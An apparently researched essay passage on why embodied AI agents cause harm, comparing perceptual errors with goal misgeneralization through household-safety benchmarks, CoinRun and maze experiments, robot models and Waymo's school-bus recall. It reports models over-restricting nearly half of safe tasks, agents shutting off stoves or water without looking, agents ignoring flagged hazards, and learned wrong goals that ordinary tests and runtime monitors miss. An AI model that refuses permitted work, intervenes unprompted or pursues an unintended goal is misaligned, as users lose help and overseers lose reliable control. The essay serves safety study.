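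Torres-Fonseca and colleagues infer that the models put the task ahead of safety, because some models plan well when there is no hazard. With the description, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of ordinary steps that involved handling something, far more often than it removed a hazard. The inference is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the expected action in 60.5% of such steps and removed 60.1% of hazards, so its failures may reflect a general difficulty in choosing the expected action.

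The recognition scores are also somewhat inflated. In scenes where the researchers had added no hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro still reported one 87% of the time, even with the description. It got credit only for naming the right hazard, so it could not score well just by answering yes, but a model that nearly always names a hazard will sometimes be right by luck.

### Ignored, or never noticed?

The researchers also sorted 162 errors by hand. In the largest group, 55 errors, the model identified the hazard when serving as a judge but did not remove it when acting. In 43, it failed to detect the hazard in either role. In 42, it misread the scene and reported an irrelevant or nonexistent hazard. Most of the other 22 came from gaps in physical knowledge, such as failing to recognize that a spoon in a microwave is dangerous, or from the model losing track of what it had already done.

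Torres-Fonseca and colleagues call the largest group "hazard ignored", but their evidence doesn't quite show that the agent knew about a danger and went ahead anyway, because the judge and the acting agent were separate runs of the same model. In their example, the judge reported a phone in the sink, while the acting agent wrote that there were no hazards and turned on the tap. The model could find the phone when asked to look for hazards, but it may not have noticed it while washing something. A driver looking for a house number can miss a cyclist in the same way.

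The ranking of the two largest groups is also uncertain. If both errors were equally common, a random sample of 98 would split 55 to 43 or more unevenly about one time in four. Failures to detect the hazard came mostly from image-only tests, so a sample with more of those tests could have reversed the order. In the robot transcripts that Sun and colleagues read, perception failure was the most common error.

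A further experiment gives better evidence about the "ignored" hazards. The researchers passed the judge's answer to the acting agent, using the nine open models and the full description. Qwen 3 VL 32B had removed dangerous objects from the microwave in 0.7% of scenes, and now did so in 71.1%. It was therefore able to remove them but had lacked a prompt to consider the hazard. Across all six hazards, however, its success rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, although the judge had correctly named 57.2% of them. In many scenes, the acting agent received a correct warning and still did not act on it.

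### The perfect-perception test

Comparing the two conditions amounts to a perfect-perception test. It is cleaner than Uber's re-simulation of the Tempe crash because only the description changes. If the harm disappears, perception was the cause; otherwise, an investigator should look at what the agent knows, how it plans or what goal it pursues.

Over many scenes, the test gives a number. Let S be the share of scenes in which the agent fails using its sensors, and D the share in which it fails with the description. The share of failures due to perception is then

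(S − D) / S

Gemini 2.5 Pro left 66.9% of hazards in place with images alone and 39.9% with the description, so perception accounts for about 40% of its failures (27.0 / 66.9). For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the figure is about 10%. Qwen usually failed even with a correct description, so its lower figure doesn't mean it perceives hazards better.

The average hides large differences between hazards. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

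| Hazard | Recognised, image only | Removed, image only | Removed, with description | Share of failures due to perception, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in microwave | 28.6% | 14.3% | 92.9% | 92% |
| Lit burner | 100% | 29.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Object in sink | 21.4% | 7.1% | 35.7% | 31% |
| Open cabinet | 29.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Object on dirty floor | 85.7% | 35.7% | 28.6% | none (slightly worse with description) |
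| Open fridge | 50.0% | 100% | 91.7% | no failures with images |

Judging from the percentages, each hazard had only 12 to 17 scenes, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. The microwave hazard is a clear case of failed perception, because the model seldom recognised it in the image but nearly always removed the object once it had the description.

The open cabinet showed the opposite pattern. With the description, the model recognised the hazard in 76.5% of scenes when acting as a judge. When acting in the kitchen, it closed the cabinet in only two of 17 scenes, the same number as with the image alone, so better perception did not change how often it acted. This does not necessarily indicate a bad goal, since many careful cooks leave a cabinet open for a minute, and the researchers counted anything except closing it at once as a failure. But the model's instructions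 did tell it to deal with hazards first.

### What a description adds besides sight

The lit burner results show a weakness in the test. The formula attributes every failure to turn off the burner to perception, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, recognised the burner as a hazard in every image. Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised it in 95.8% of images, but turned it off in only 4.2% of scenes with images alone and 71.2% with the description.

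So these models could detect the burner well enough, and the description probably helped by directing their attention to it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues similarly suggest that a compact text may be easier for an acting model to use than a whole image. The perfect-perception test counts both effects as perception. Asking the model about the image separately, as this study did, helps to tell them apart.

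Lu, Chen and colleagues make a related objection in *IS-Bench*, that text-only safety tests can give away the hazard the agent is supposed to find, with phrases such as "a plate covered with stains". They tested agents on 161 simulated household tasks and concluded that the main bottleneck was "perception and awareness of safety risks". This seems to contradict the SafetyALFRED results, but the disagreement may be small, because a model that can find a phone in the sink but doesn't take it into account while washing up also lacks awareness.

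A description can also make an agent perform worse. Gemma 3 27B closed the open fridge in 27.8% of scenes with images alone and in 1.6% with the description. The formula subtracts one total from another, so scenes that got worse cancel out scenes that got better. Comparing the two runs scene by scene would avoid this.

A real kitchen doesn't come with a description like the simulator's, which includes each object's mass, temperature and exact position. An ordinary camera can't measure some of these, so even if a failure disappears when the agent has the description, better image recognition might not prevent it in a real home. Without a simulator, a person has to write the description, and someone who decides to mention the fork in the microwave has already done part of the agent's job by picking out the hazard.

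### Scoring each stage separately

Other researchers have tried to locate failures by scoring perception separately. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested five models in simulated homes and scored how well they named the objects in a scene, made a plan and carried it out. On harmless instructions, all five scored 100% for perception, but they produced a valid plan 72% to 95% of the time and completed the task 5% to 70% of the time.

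Perception scores were still 95% to 100% on dangerous instructions, such as poisoning someone's drink, and the models differed mainly in the stages after perception. GPT-4o refused to plan 85% of the tasks that would harm a person, while Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 32%.

These results don't show that perception is solved. The score measures the share of relevant objects the model named, with no penalty for naming extra ones, and naming a cup is much easier than recognising that its position is dangerous. In this study, the danger was also in the instruction, so a model could recognise it from the instruction alone.

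In *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), Cui, Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on 1,632 tasks. The model first had to choose the right kind of response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or proceeding with precautions. It then had to explain the risk correctly and propose a workable next step. Cui and colleagues scored these stages in order and stopped at the first failure.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results. On single-image tasks, it chose the right kind of response 72.6% of the time, also explained the risk correctly 69.6% of the time, and also handled the situation adequately 56.1% of the time. Its success rate therefore fell by only 3 points when it had to explain the risk, but by another 13.5 when it had to handle it. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in tasks that unfolded over several images and required precautions. Even when it had chosen the right response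 and understood the risk, it handled the situation inadequately 27.1% of the time.

Perception could have caused more than 3 points' worth of failures. A model that overlooked an exposed blade would probably choose to proceed and fail at the first stage, so nobody would score its explanation of the risk. Such cases seem to be rare for Claude Opus 5.5, which wrongly proceeded in 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for another response. It erred towards caution much more often, unnecessarily restricting 49.2% of the tasks that were safe to carry out.

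The instructions also revealed many of the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32.3% of the single-image tasks from the instructions alone, compared with 50.3% when it also saw the image. The images came from a video generator because many of the hazards are too rare or dangerous to film. A generated scene may show a hazard more clearly than a real one would.

Perception seems to matter more when the model has to follow a moving scene. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed models 438 videos of robots doing something unsafe and scored whether they raised the alarm in time. The remaining failures came mainly from overlooked objects and faulty reasoning. False alarms were also common. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 93.6% of the videos, but in 66.9% it raised the alarm before the robot did anything dangerous. Every video contained a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm would have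 had a perfect detection rate.

Some agents fail because they act before they look. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed six models in a simulated house with a robot, cameras and alarms. A smoke alarm could be caused by a pan fire, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor, and the agent could check before acting. Several models, including GPT-6 Astra, turned off the stove or the water main before taking a picture, even when nothing was wrong. A better vision system would not have prevented these mistakes, because the agents acted without using their cameras. Across all six models, more than twice as many failures involved a wrongful intervention as a missed one.

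### Why these figures do not apply to real accidents

The 40% figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on the choice of hazards, so it is not an estimate of how many robot accidents result from bad perception. The SafetyALFRED average gives all six hazards equal weight, but they are not equally common in any real kitchen. Suppose a home had only microwave and cabinet hazards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled them as it did in the study. Perception would account for 82% of its failures if nine in ten hazards were in the microwave, but 9% if nine in ten were open cabinets.

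The figure also varies with the system and the task. In *PRISM* (2026), a household agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks with a true list of visible objects and 62% when a vision model supplied the list. By the same formula, perception accounts for about a third of the failures with the vision model. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of agents that control a movable camera, puts the share at 46.7%, but by a different method. The researchers counted every task that failed because of a perception error as a success, which assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. That assumption is risky, because many agents in SafetyALFRED still failed when they had a correct description.

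None of the SafetyALFRED hazards involves mistaking a person or an animal for something else, and the agents choose actions in words, one at a time, while the simulation is paused. The Uber car, which did not run on a language model, had only seconds to react. Real accidents also include only the failures that fences, drivers and emergency brakes did not stop. If those safeguards stop some kinds of error more often than others, the causes of accidents will differ from the causes of failures in a simulator.

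Even a complete record of real accidents would not yield a simple percentage, because an accident can have several necessary causes. A tally that allowed only one cause per accident would have to leave out either the wrong labels or the inattentive driver in the Tempe crash.

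## The CoinRun experiment: the wrong goal with sight intact

An agent that keeps failing even with a correct description of the scene may have learned the wrong goal. In the standard example, an agent trained to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game, runs skilfully past the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. Nobody gets hurt in CoinRun, but researchers can change one thing at a time and rerun the game, which they can't do with a crash.

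### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have not trained on. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level. A single coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between, and touching an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which also ends the level.

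Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. They reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. The agent received only the image on the screen, and a neural network turned it directly into a move. Training strengthened the moves that led to reward. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still jumped gaps and dodged monsters, but headed for the end of the level and collected the coin only if the coin happened to be in its way.

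The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for collecting the coin. But in every training level, "collect the coin" and "get to the end" required the same moves, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Koch and colleagues accept that it is unreasonable to expect the agent to guess which goal its makers meant, but they argue that real tasks also contain many things that reliably accompany the reward in training and may not do so later.

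### How often the agent misses the coin

For *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the researchers made the coin invisible and their agent earned almost the same reward, so it had probably been hitting most of its coins by accident.

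Varying the coin's position a little during training largely removes the problem in this game. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as that share rose. Even 2% made a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

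In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one required different moves. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

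They also proved why a small share may not be enough. Suppose that perfect play earns 1 point per level, and that an agent with the wrong goal earns nothing in the 1% of levels where the goals differ. That agent still averages 0.99, so training that only gets agents to within 0.02 of the best possible score can stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by having another program choose the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. This usually made levels where the goals differ more common in training, and in one of the maze games 1% was then enough. But the method cannot help if no training level separates the goals and the program cannot make one.

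### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, they trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

In another maze, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem in a random place. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star. The case study *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference for colour over shape in an agent trained on a yellow line, which preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The trained agents could still navigate well, reaching an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

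In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, many of them new to it. They scored each object by how strongly an agent favoured it, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar objects, and their consistency is a good reason to describe them as having goals at all. When agents had trained on one object and then on another, their preference for the first often persisted.

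In the remaining game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. That looks like a perceptual category error as well as a wrong goal, since the agent treated a picture of a key it already had as a key to collect.

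### A wrong goal or a lost skill

One agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* showed either a capability failure or a wrong goal, depending on what the researchers changed. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. It got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers turned its view upside down. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner expertly, was penalised repeatedly, and scored lower than an agent that did nothing would have.

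Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test based on whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent has a goal than if it doesn't. For the first probability, they average over many possible goals and allow for occasional slips. For the second, they average over many fixed rules, such as "when facing a wall, turn left".

They tried this on a simple grid. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path was goal-directed when it led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The definition therefore separates clear cases, but the researchers had generated these paths by rule to imitate the two failures. They also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that choosing which goals to average over is hard.

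*Goal Misgeneralization* adds a condition, that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. It counts an agent as capable if a little extra training would be enough. The CoinRun agent probably qualifies. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent 100,000 further steps of training towards the coin, 0.05% of the original amount, and it then collected 71.70% of coins. (They used a proprietary method belonging to their own company, so others can't easily check the result.)

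Researchers don't always apply the distinction strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. By the definitions above, getting stuck looks more like a capability failure.

### Did the agent take the wall for the coin?

The software in Uber's car had a label for pedestrians, and investigators could see in the log that the software never used it. The CoinRun network has no such label for coins, so one could argue that the agent has the right goal but runs to the end because it mistakes the end wall for the coin. That would be a perceptual category error, like the Patriot battery's.

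Most of the evidence fits both descriptions.

| Test | If the agent takes the wall for the coin | If the agent simply heads right | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | runs to the wall | runs to the wall | ran to the wall |
| Make the coin invisible | little change | little change | little change |
| Leave a visible coin behind an agent at the wall | stays at the wall | stays at the wall | kept jumping against the wall |
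| Let the agent pass through the wall | stops at the wall or comes back | keeps going right | kept going right every time |

The test with the visible coin, from Armstrong and colleagues, rules out an agent that recognises the coin and is trying to get it. But an agent that mistook the wall for the coin and the coin for scenery would also stay at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested between the descriptions by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that took the wall for the coin should have stopped there. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't seeking any object. It isn't conclusive, because in training the level always ended when the agent reached the coin, so the network had never learned what to do after that.

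The network also produces a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic helps to train the part that chooses moves, but does not choose any itself. Using 950 images, the researchers found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no detectable difference. So the critic treated the wall as the sign of reward, while the part choosing the moves ran straight through it. It is fair to say either that the critic mistook the wall for the coin or that it learned that reward comes at the wall, which had been true in every training level.

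### What the networks registered

The phrase "sight intact" may also be too strong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) concluded that its CoinRun agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all". The researchers trained a helper program to decide, at each step, whether the agent or an expert should make the move. When the helper worked from the screen image, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. When it worked from the agent's internal state, it apparently could not detect the coin, and it called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), mostly near ledges.

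That internal state came from the last layer before the network's output, where training does little to preserve information that doesn't affect the next move. Earlier layers may have detected the coin without passing that information on. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the original experiments, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) looked for parts of the network that respond to coins. With the coins moved, they found several parts that responded both to coins and to other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and considered the result inconclusive.

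So the CoinRun agent saw well enough to do everything its training had rewarded, which did not include telling a coin from its surroundings. In that respect it is a little like the lawnmower that has no category for hedgehogs.

One of the cheese mazes is a better example of a wrong goal with sight intact. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. About halfway through the network are 128 grids of numbers, and in 11 of them the position of the high values matched the cheese's location in the maze. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split in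 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Changing a single number by hand was often enough to send the agent to a spot the researchers chose.

This network registered where the cheese was and used that information, but it sometimes went to the corner anyway. In roughly 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose, it took the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

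### Can a goal be separated from its concepts?

A deeper objection is that "wrong goal" and "wrong label" may be two names for the same fault. What a goal is about depends on the agent's concepts. An agent without a concept of a coin can't have the goal of collecting coins, so its lack of that goal isn't a separate fault from its lack of the concept.

Suppose an agent sorts what it sees with a classifier c, gives each category a value U, and heads for whatever has the highest U(c(x)). One such agent labels everything correctly but gives walls a value of 1 and coins a value of 0. Another has the intended values, 1 for coins and 0 for walls, but labels the wall "coin" and the coin "wall". For both agents, U(c(wall)) = 1 and U(c(coin)) = 0. They will make the same moves in every possible level, so no test of behaviour can show which one has the wrong goal.

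This is correct, but only if the label has a single use. If the same label also fed a counter of the coins on the screen, the mislabelling agent would count the wall as a coin and the other would not. A driverless car uses its labels both to forecast an object's path and to choose a response to it. Engineers also fix what the labels mean in advance, with examples that people have labelled, so the label "vehicle" on a pedestrian is wrong whatever the car then does. CoinRun's network has no label with several uses and none with a meaning fixed in advance, so the choice between the two descriptions may be partly a matter of convenience, though running through the wall makes "it heads right" the simpler one.

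*Goal Misgeneralization* also makes the distinction between wrong goals and perceptual errors less clear, because it counts some image classifiers as examples of wrong goals. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The paper suggests treating this as a learned goal of detecting rulers instead of tumours. By the same reasoning, if a car's classifier learned to look for crosswalks instead of people, the classifier would have the wrong goal. The car would still have the right goal, but would make a perceptual category error because its classifier had learned the wrong task. Both descriptions can be true, as long as it is clear whether each refers to the part or the whole machine.

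Correct concepts would not guarantee the right goal either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent can have a correct model of the world and still misgeneralize. Suppose two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but for very different behaviour in some new one. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues the unintended goal would then do perfectly in training, so training may produce such an agent. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

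### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the term because he thinks it covers two different problems. An AI trained to make people happy might pursue a single concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of other things that happened to balance out in training. He compares the second case to evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants. No concept of reproductive fitness had ever guided people, so when they invented contraception, they weren't extending one wrongly.

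On this view, the CoinRun agent never had the goal "collect the coin", so it could not have generalized that goal badly. A defender of the term can reply that the description of the agent's behaviour is what generalizes. The description "it is trying to get the coin" predicted the agent's moves well in training and badly afterwards, which is all the definition requires. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that an agent need not represent its goal internally.

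The reply justifies keeping the word, but Soares's distinction is still useful here. An agent with a faulty concept pursues roughly the right thing but is wrong about what counts as an instance of it, which is close to a perceptual category error. Better concepts might fix that error. They would not help an agent whose behaviour was never connected to the concept, and the maze agent that tracks the cheese but walks to the corner is closer to that case.

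### Robots that reach for the old place

Current robot models fail much as the CoinRun agent did. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, the kind of robot model that the patch attacks disrupted. In simulation, they swapped the object named in the instruction with another object. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper on whatever was now where the named object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the right object in 42 of 200 trials. To an observer, this looks like a perceptual category error, because a robot told to pick up the butter closes its gripper on something else.

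Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image each model linked to the object's name. In π0.5, the link followed the object to its new place, even though the arm mostly went to the old one. In an earlier model, π0, the arm also went to the wrong place, but the link did not follow the object, so only π0.5 had located it.

The researchers then blocked one route through π0.5 at a time. Under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous successes, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. When they blocked the route from the instruction to movement by way of the image, the number fell to 0. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to movement, it rose to 64. So π0.5 was using the location it had found, but a habit tied to the instruction's wording usually overrode it. Neither change produced any successes in π0.

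π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 trials with every object in its usual place, even without the direct route from instruction to movement, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict. More training data might not have removed it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that extra data reduces such shortcuts only if it includes the relevant variation, here objects in new places. Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one while the model was running, with no further training. On a standard set of tasks with moved objects, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%.

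## How each failure is detected and repaired

A robot told to fetch the butter may grab the jam because it has mislabelled the jam as butter, or because it learned in training to reach for one spot on the table. More pictures of butter could fix the mislabelling, but they would not change the habit if the butter were in the same spot in every picture.

| Question | Perceptual category error | Goal misgeneralization |
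|---|---|---|
| What can a log or test reveal? | a label that doesn't match the scene; the harm stops once the agent has a correct description | often no wrong label at all; the harm continues with a correct description |
| What can warn the system while it runs? | disagreement between sensors, doubt in the classifier, a detector of unfamiliar input | very little; a detector of unfamiliar input may register that the situation is new |
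| What repairs it? | better sensors, labels and examples, or a safety rule that doesn't need the label | training in situations where the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions |
| How does one know the repair has held? | the error rate in new scenes and in use, measured again after each software change | tests that separate the two goals in ways the training did not |

### What tests can miss

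If a machine records its labels, an engineer can compare them with the video, as investigators did after the Tempe crash. The perfect-perception test then shows whether the wrong label mattered. A wrong goal doesn't cause a mismatch between the labels and the video, and the machine's scores on ordinary tests can look perfect.

Suppose that in a share q of the test scenes, the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions. A test of N scenes includes at least one of these with probability

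1 − (1 − q)^N

If 1 in 10,000 scenes would expose a failure, a test of 10,000 random scenes has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. None of CoinRun's training levels could expose the wrong goal, because the coin was always at the end, so adding a billion more such levels would not have helped.

A perceptual error can escape a test in the same way. Testing a classifier on ordinary street scenes, however many, won't show how it handles a person tumbling over the hood of another car. An engineer who thinks of that scene only has to stage or simulate it and check the classifier's label. But to find a wrong goal, the engineer has to guess which two things always occurred together in training and then build a test that separates them.

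### Warnings while the machine runs

Different types of sensor tend to fail in different conditions. A camera can fail to distinguish a dark coat from a dark road, while lidar measures the shape of whatever reflects its light. If lidar registers something solid 30 metres ahead and the camera software reports a clear road, one of them is wrong, and a monitor can slow the car without establishing which. In Tempe, the radar labelled Elaine Herzberg "vehicle" and within half a second the lidar labelled her "other", so a monitor could have detected the disagreement more than five seconds before the impact.

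Comparing sensors can't reveal an error they share. Li and colleagues also list the fragility of systems that combine several types of sensor as one of the field's overlooked problems.

Doubt in the classifier is another possible warning, but only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.8. Engineers can partly correct an overconfident classifier after training. The classifier gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels whose scores differ by d, the lower-scoring label gets the probability

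1 / (1 + e^d)

Suppose the classifier scores "other" 12 points above "person". The probability of "person" is then about 0.000006, which is below the stopping threshold of 0.0001 from the first section, so the car keeps driving. If tests show that the classifier is overconfident, engineers can divide every score by a constant, say 2. The gap shrinks to 6 points, the probability of "person" rises to about 0.0025, and the car should stop. The correction doesn't help a planner that receives only the most likely label, because the order of the labels hasn't changed.

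The constant is based on familiar pictures, so it may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This takes more computing power, and networks trained on the same pictures often make the same mistakes.

A detector of unfamiliar input measures how much a picture differs from the training data. One common design takes the numbers in a late layer of the classifier, which act as a summary of the picture, and compares them with the average summary for each known label. If the picture's summary is far from every average, the detector raises an alarm.

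Unfamiliar objects are rare, so most of the detector's alarms can be false even when it is usually right. Suppose that 1 object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. Among a million objects, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 familiar ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A car can't brake hard at every alarm, but it could slow down slightly. Language models that watch robots for danger have a similar problem, and they raised many premature alarms on HomeSafe-Bench.

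### Confident errors

These monitors help least when a classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong label. The Tornado's flight path over Kuwait fitted the criteria for a missile, so it contained nothing unfamiliar for a monitor to detect. A classifier can also mislabel an altered stop sign with near certainty.

Strange inputs can also produce confident errors. Many networks compute scores that are piecewise linear in the input, so far from the training data, the scores grow roughly in proportion to the distance. Moving an input ten times as far out can increase the top class's lead over the runner-up from 4 points to 40. The runner-up's probability falls from about 2% to practically zero, even though the training data provide less evidence for classifying the more distant input.

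One protection is to require positive evidence before an irreversible act, as surgeons do with the critical view of safety, because the rule applies even when nobody has doubts.

An agent with the wrong goal may not set off any of these alarms, because its sensors can agree and its labels can be right. A detector of unfamiliar input has the best chance of catching the failure, since goal misgeneralization appears in new situations. But it may miss a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved, because every part of the level is familiar. The helper program that Trinh and colleagues trained for CoinRun responded to the coin when it worked from the screen image, but not when it worked from the agent's internal state.

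### The standard for hazards without a fault

Car makers have separate standards for broken parts and for designs that aren't good enough. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed brake sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. These can be insufficiencies of performance, such as a camera that can't make out a person at night, or of specification, which would include a list of labels with no entry for animals. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

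Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know about the scenario and whether it is hazardous for their car. A pedestrian on a crosswalk in daylight should be known and not hazardous. For Uber in 2018, a person crossing mid-block was known and hazardous, since the company trained its operators to watch for such people. For Cruise, a person whom another car had thrown into the lane was unknown and hazardous. The fourth category is scenarios that nobody has thought of but that the car would handle safely.

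Engineers reduce known hazards by changing the design or by restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones with simulations, test drives and reports from cars in use. They can never show that they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

The same sorting works for a wrong goal. A scene where the learned goal conflicts with the intended one is an unknown hazard until somebody thinks of it. A scenario can also change groups unnoticed when new software mishandles something the old software handled well.

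### Repairing a goal

Better sensors and labels don't repair a wrong goal, because the agent may already have the information it needs, as the maze-solving network and the robot model π0.5 did.

The main repair is training that breaks the misleading correlation, as when researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of levels. The new training examples have to separate the coin from the end of the level. Ten thousand new pictures of coins in different colours and lighting, all at the end of the level, would teach an agent to recognise coins, but it would still run to the end when the coin was elsewhere.

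Varied training data can repair both perceptual errors and wrong goals. Suppose that nearly every pedestrian in a car's training data is on a crosswalk. A classifier may learn to detect the stripes instead of the person, which is a perceptual error. A network that learned to drive by imitation may learn to slow down for crosswalks instead of people, which is a wrong goal. Recordings of people crossing mid-block would help with both, as long as the drivers slowed down. Safeguards outside the agent also protect against both. For example, a fence stops a robot from reaching a worker whether the robot has mislabeled the worker or has the wrong goal.

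To check a repaired goal, engineers need to test it on variation they kept out of training. The CoinRun agent that trained with the coin only in the last fifth of the level passed such a test.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has repaired its robotaxis' software several times with publicly known results, and the best-documented repair concerns school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that had failed to do so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

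In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In some cases, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The design feature was older, but this behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions.

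Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, found the cause in October, and updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then the company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

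### Perception or a driving decision?

According to Waymo, the cars recognised the bus well enough to slow down or stop for it, and the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working. The error came later, when the software classified the car as blocking someone and prioritised moving out of the way over staying where it was.

The ranking is a driving decision. The judgement is closer to perception, because it can be an event misclassification, like the Cruise software's "side impact". A bus that is picking up children is not waiting for the car opposite to move. The change in prediction software brought on the misjudgement, but the repair that Waymo describes changed the ranking, so that a car no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of remaining stopped for the bus. (The update also included unspecified "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses.)

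The result of a perfect-perception test here would depend on what the description included. If the car were told only that a school bus with flashing lights was ahead, it would presumably have moved off, since it had already stopped on that information, but it would probably have stayed if told that it wasn't blocking anyone.

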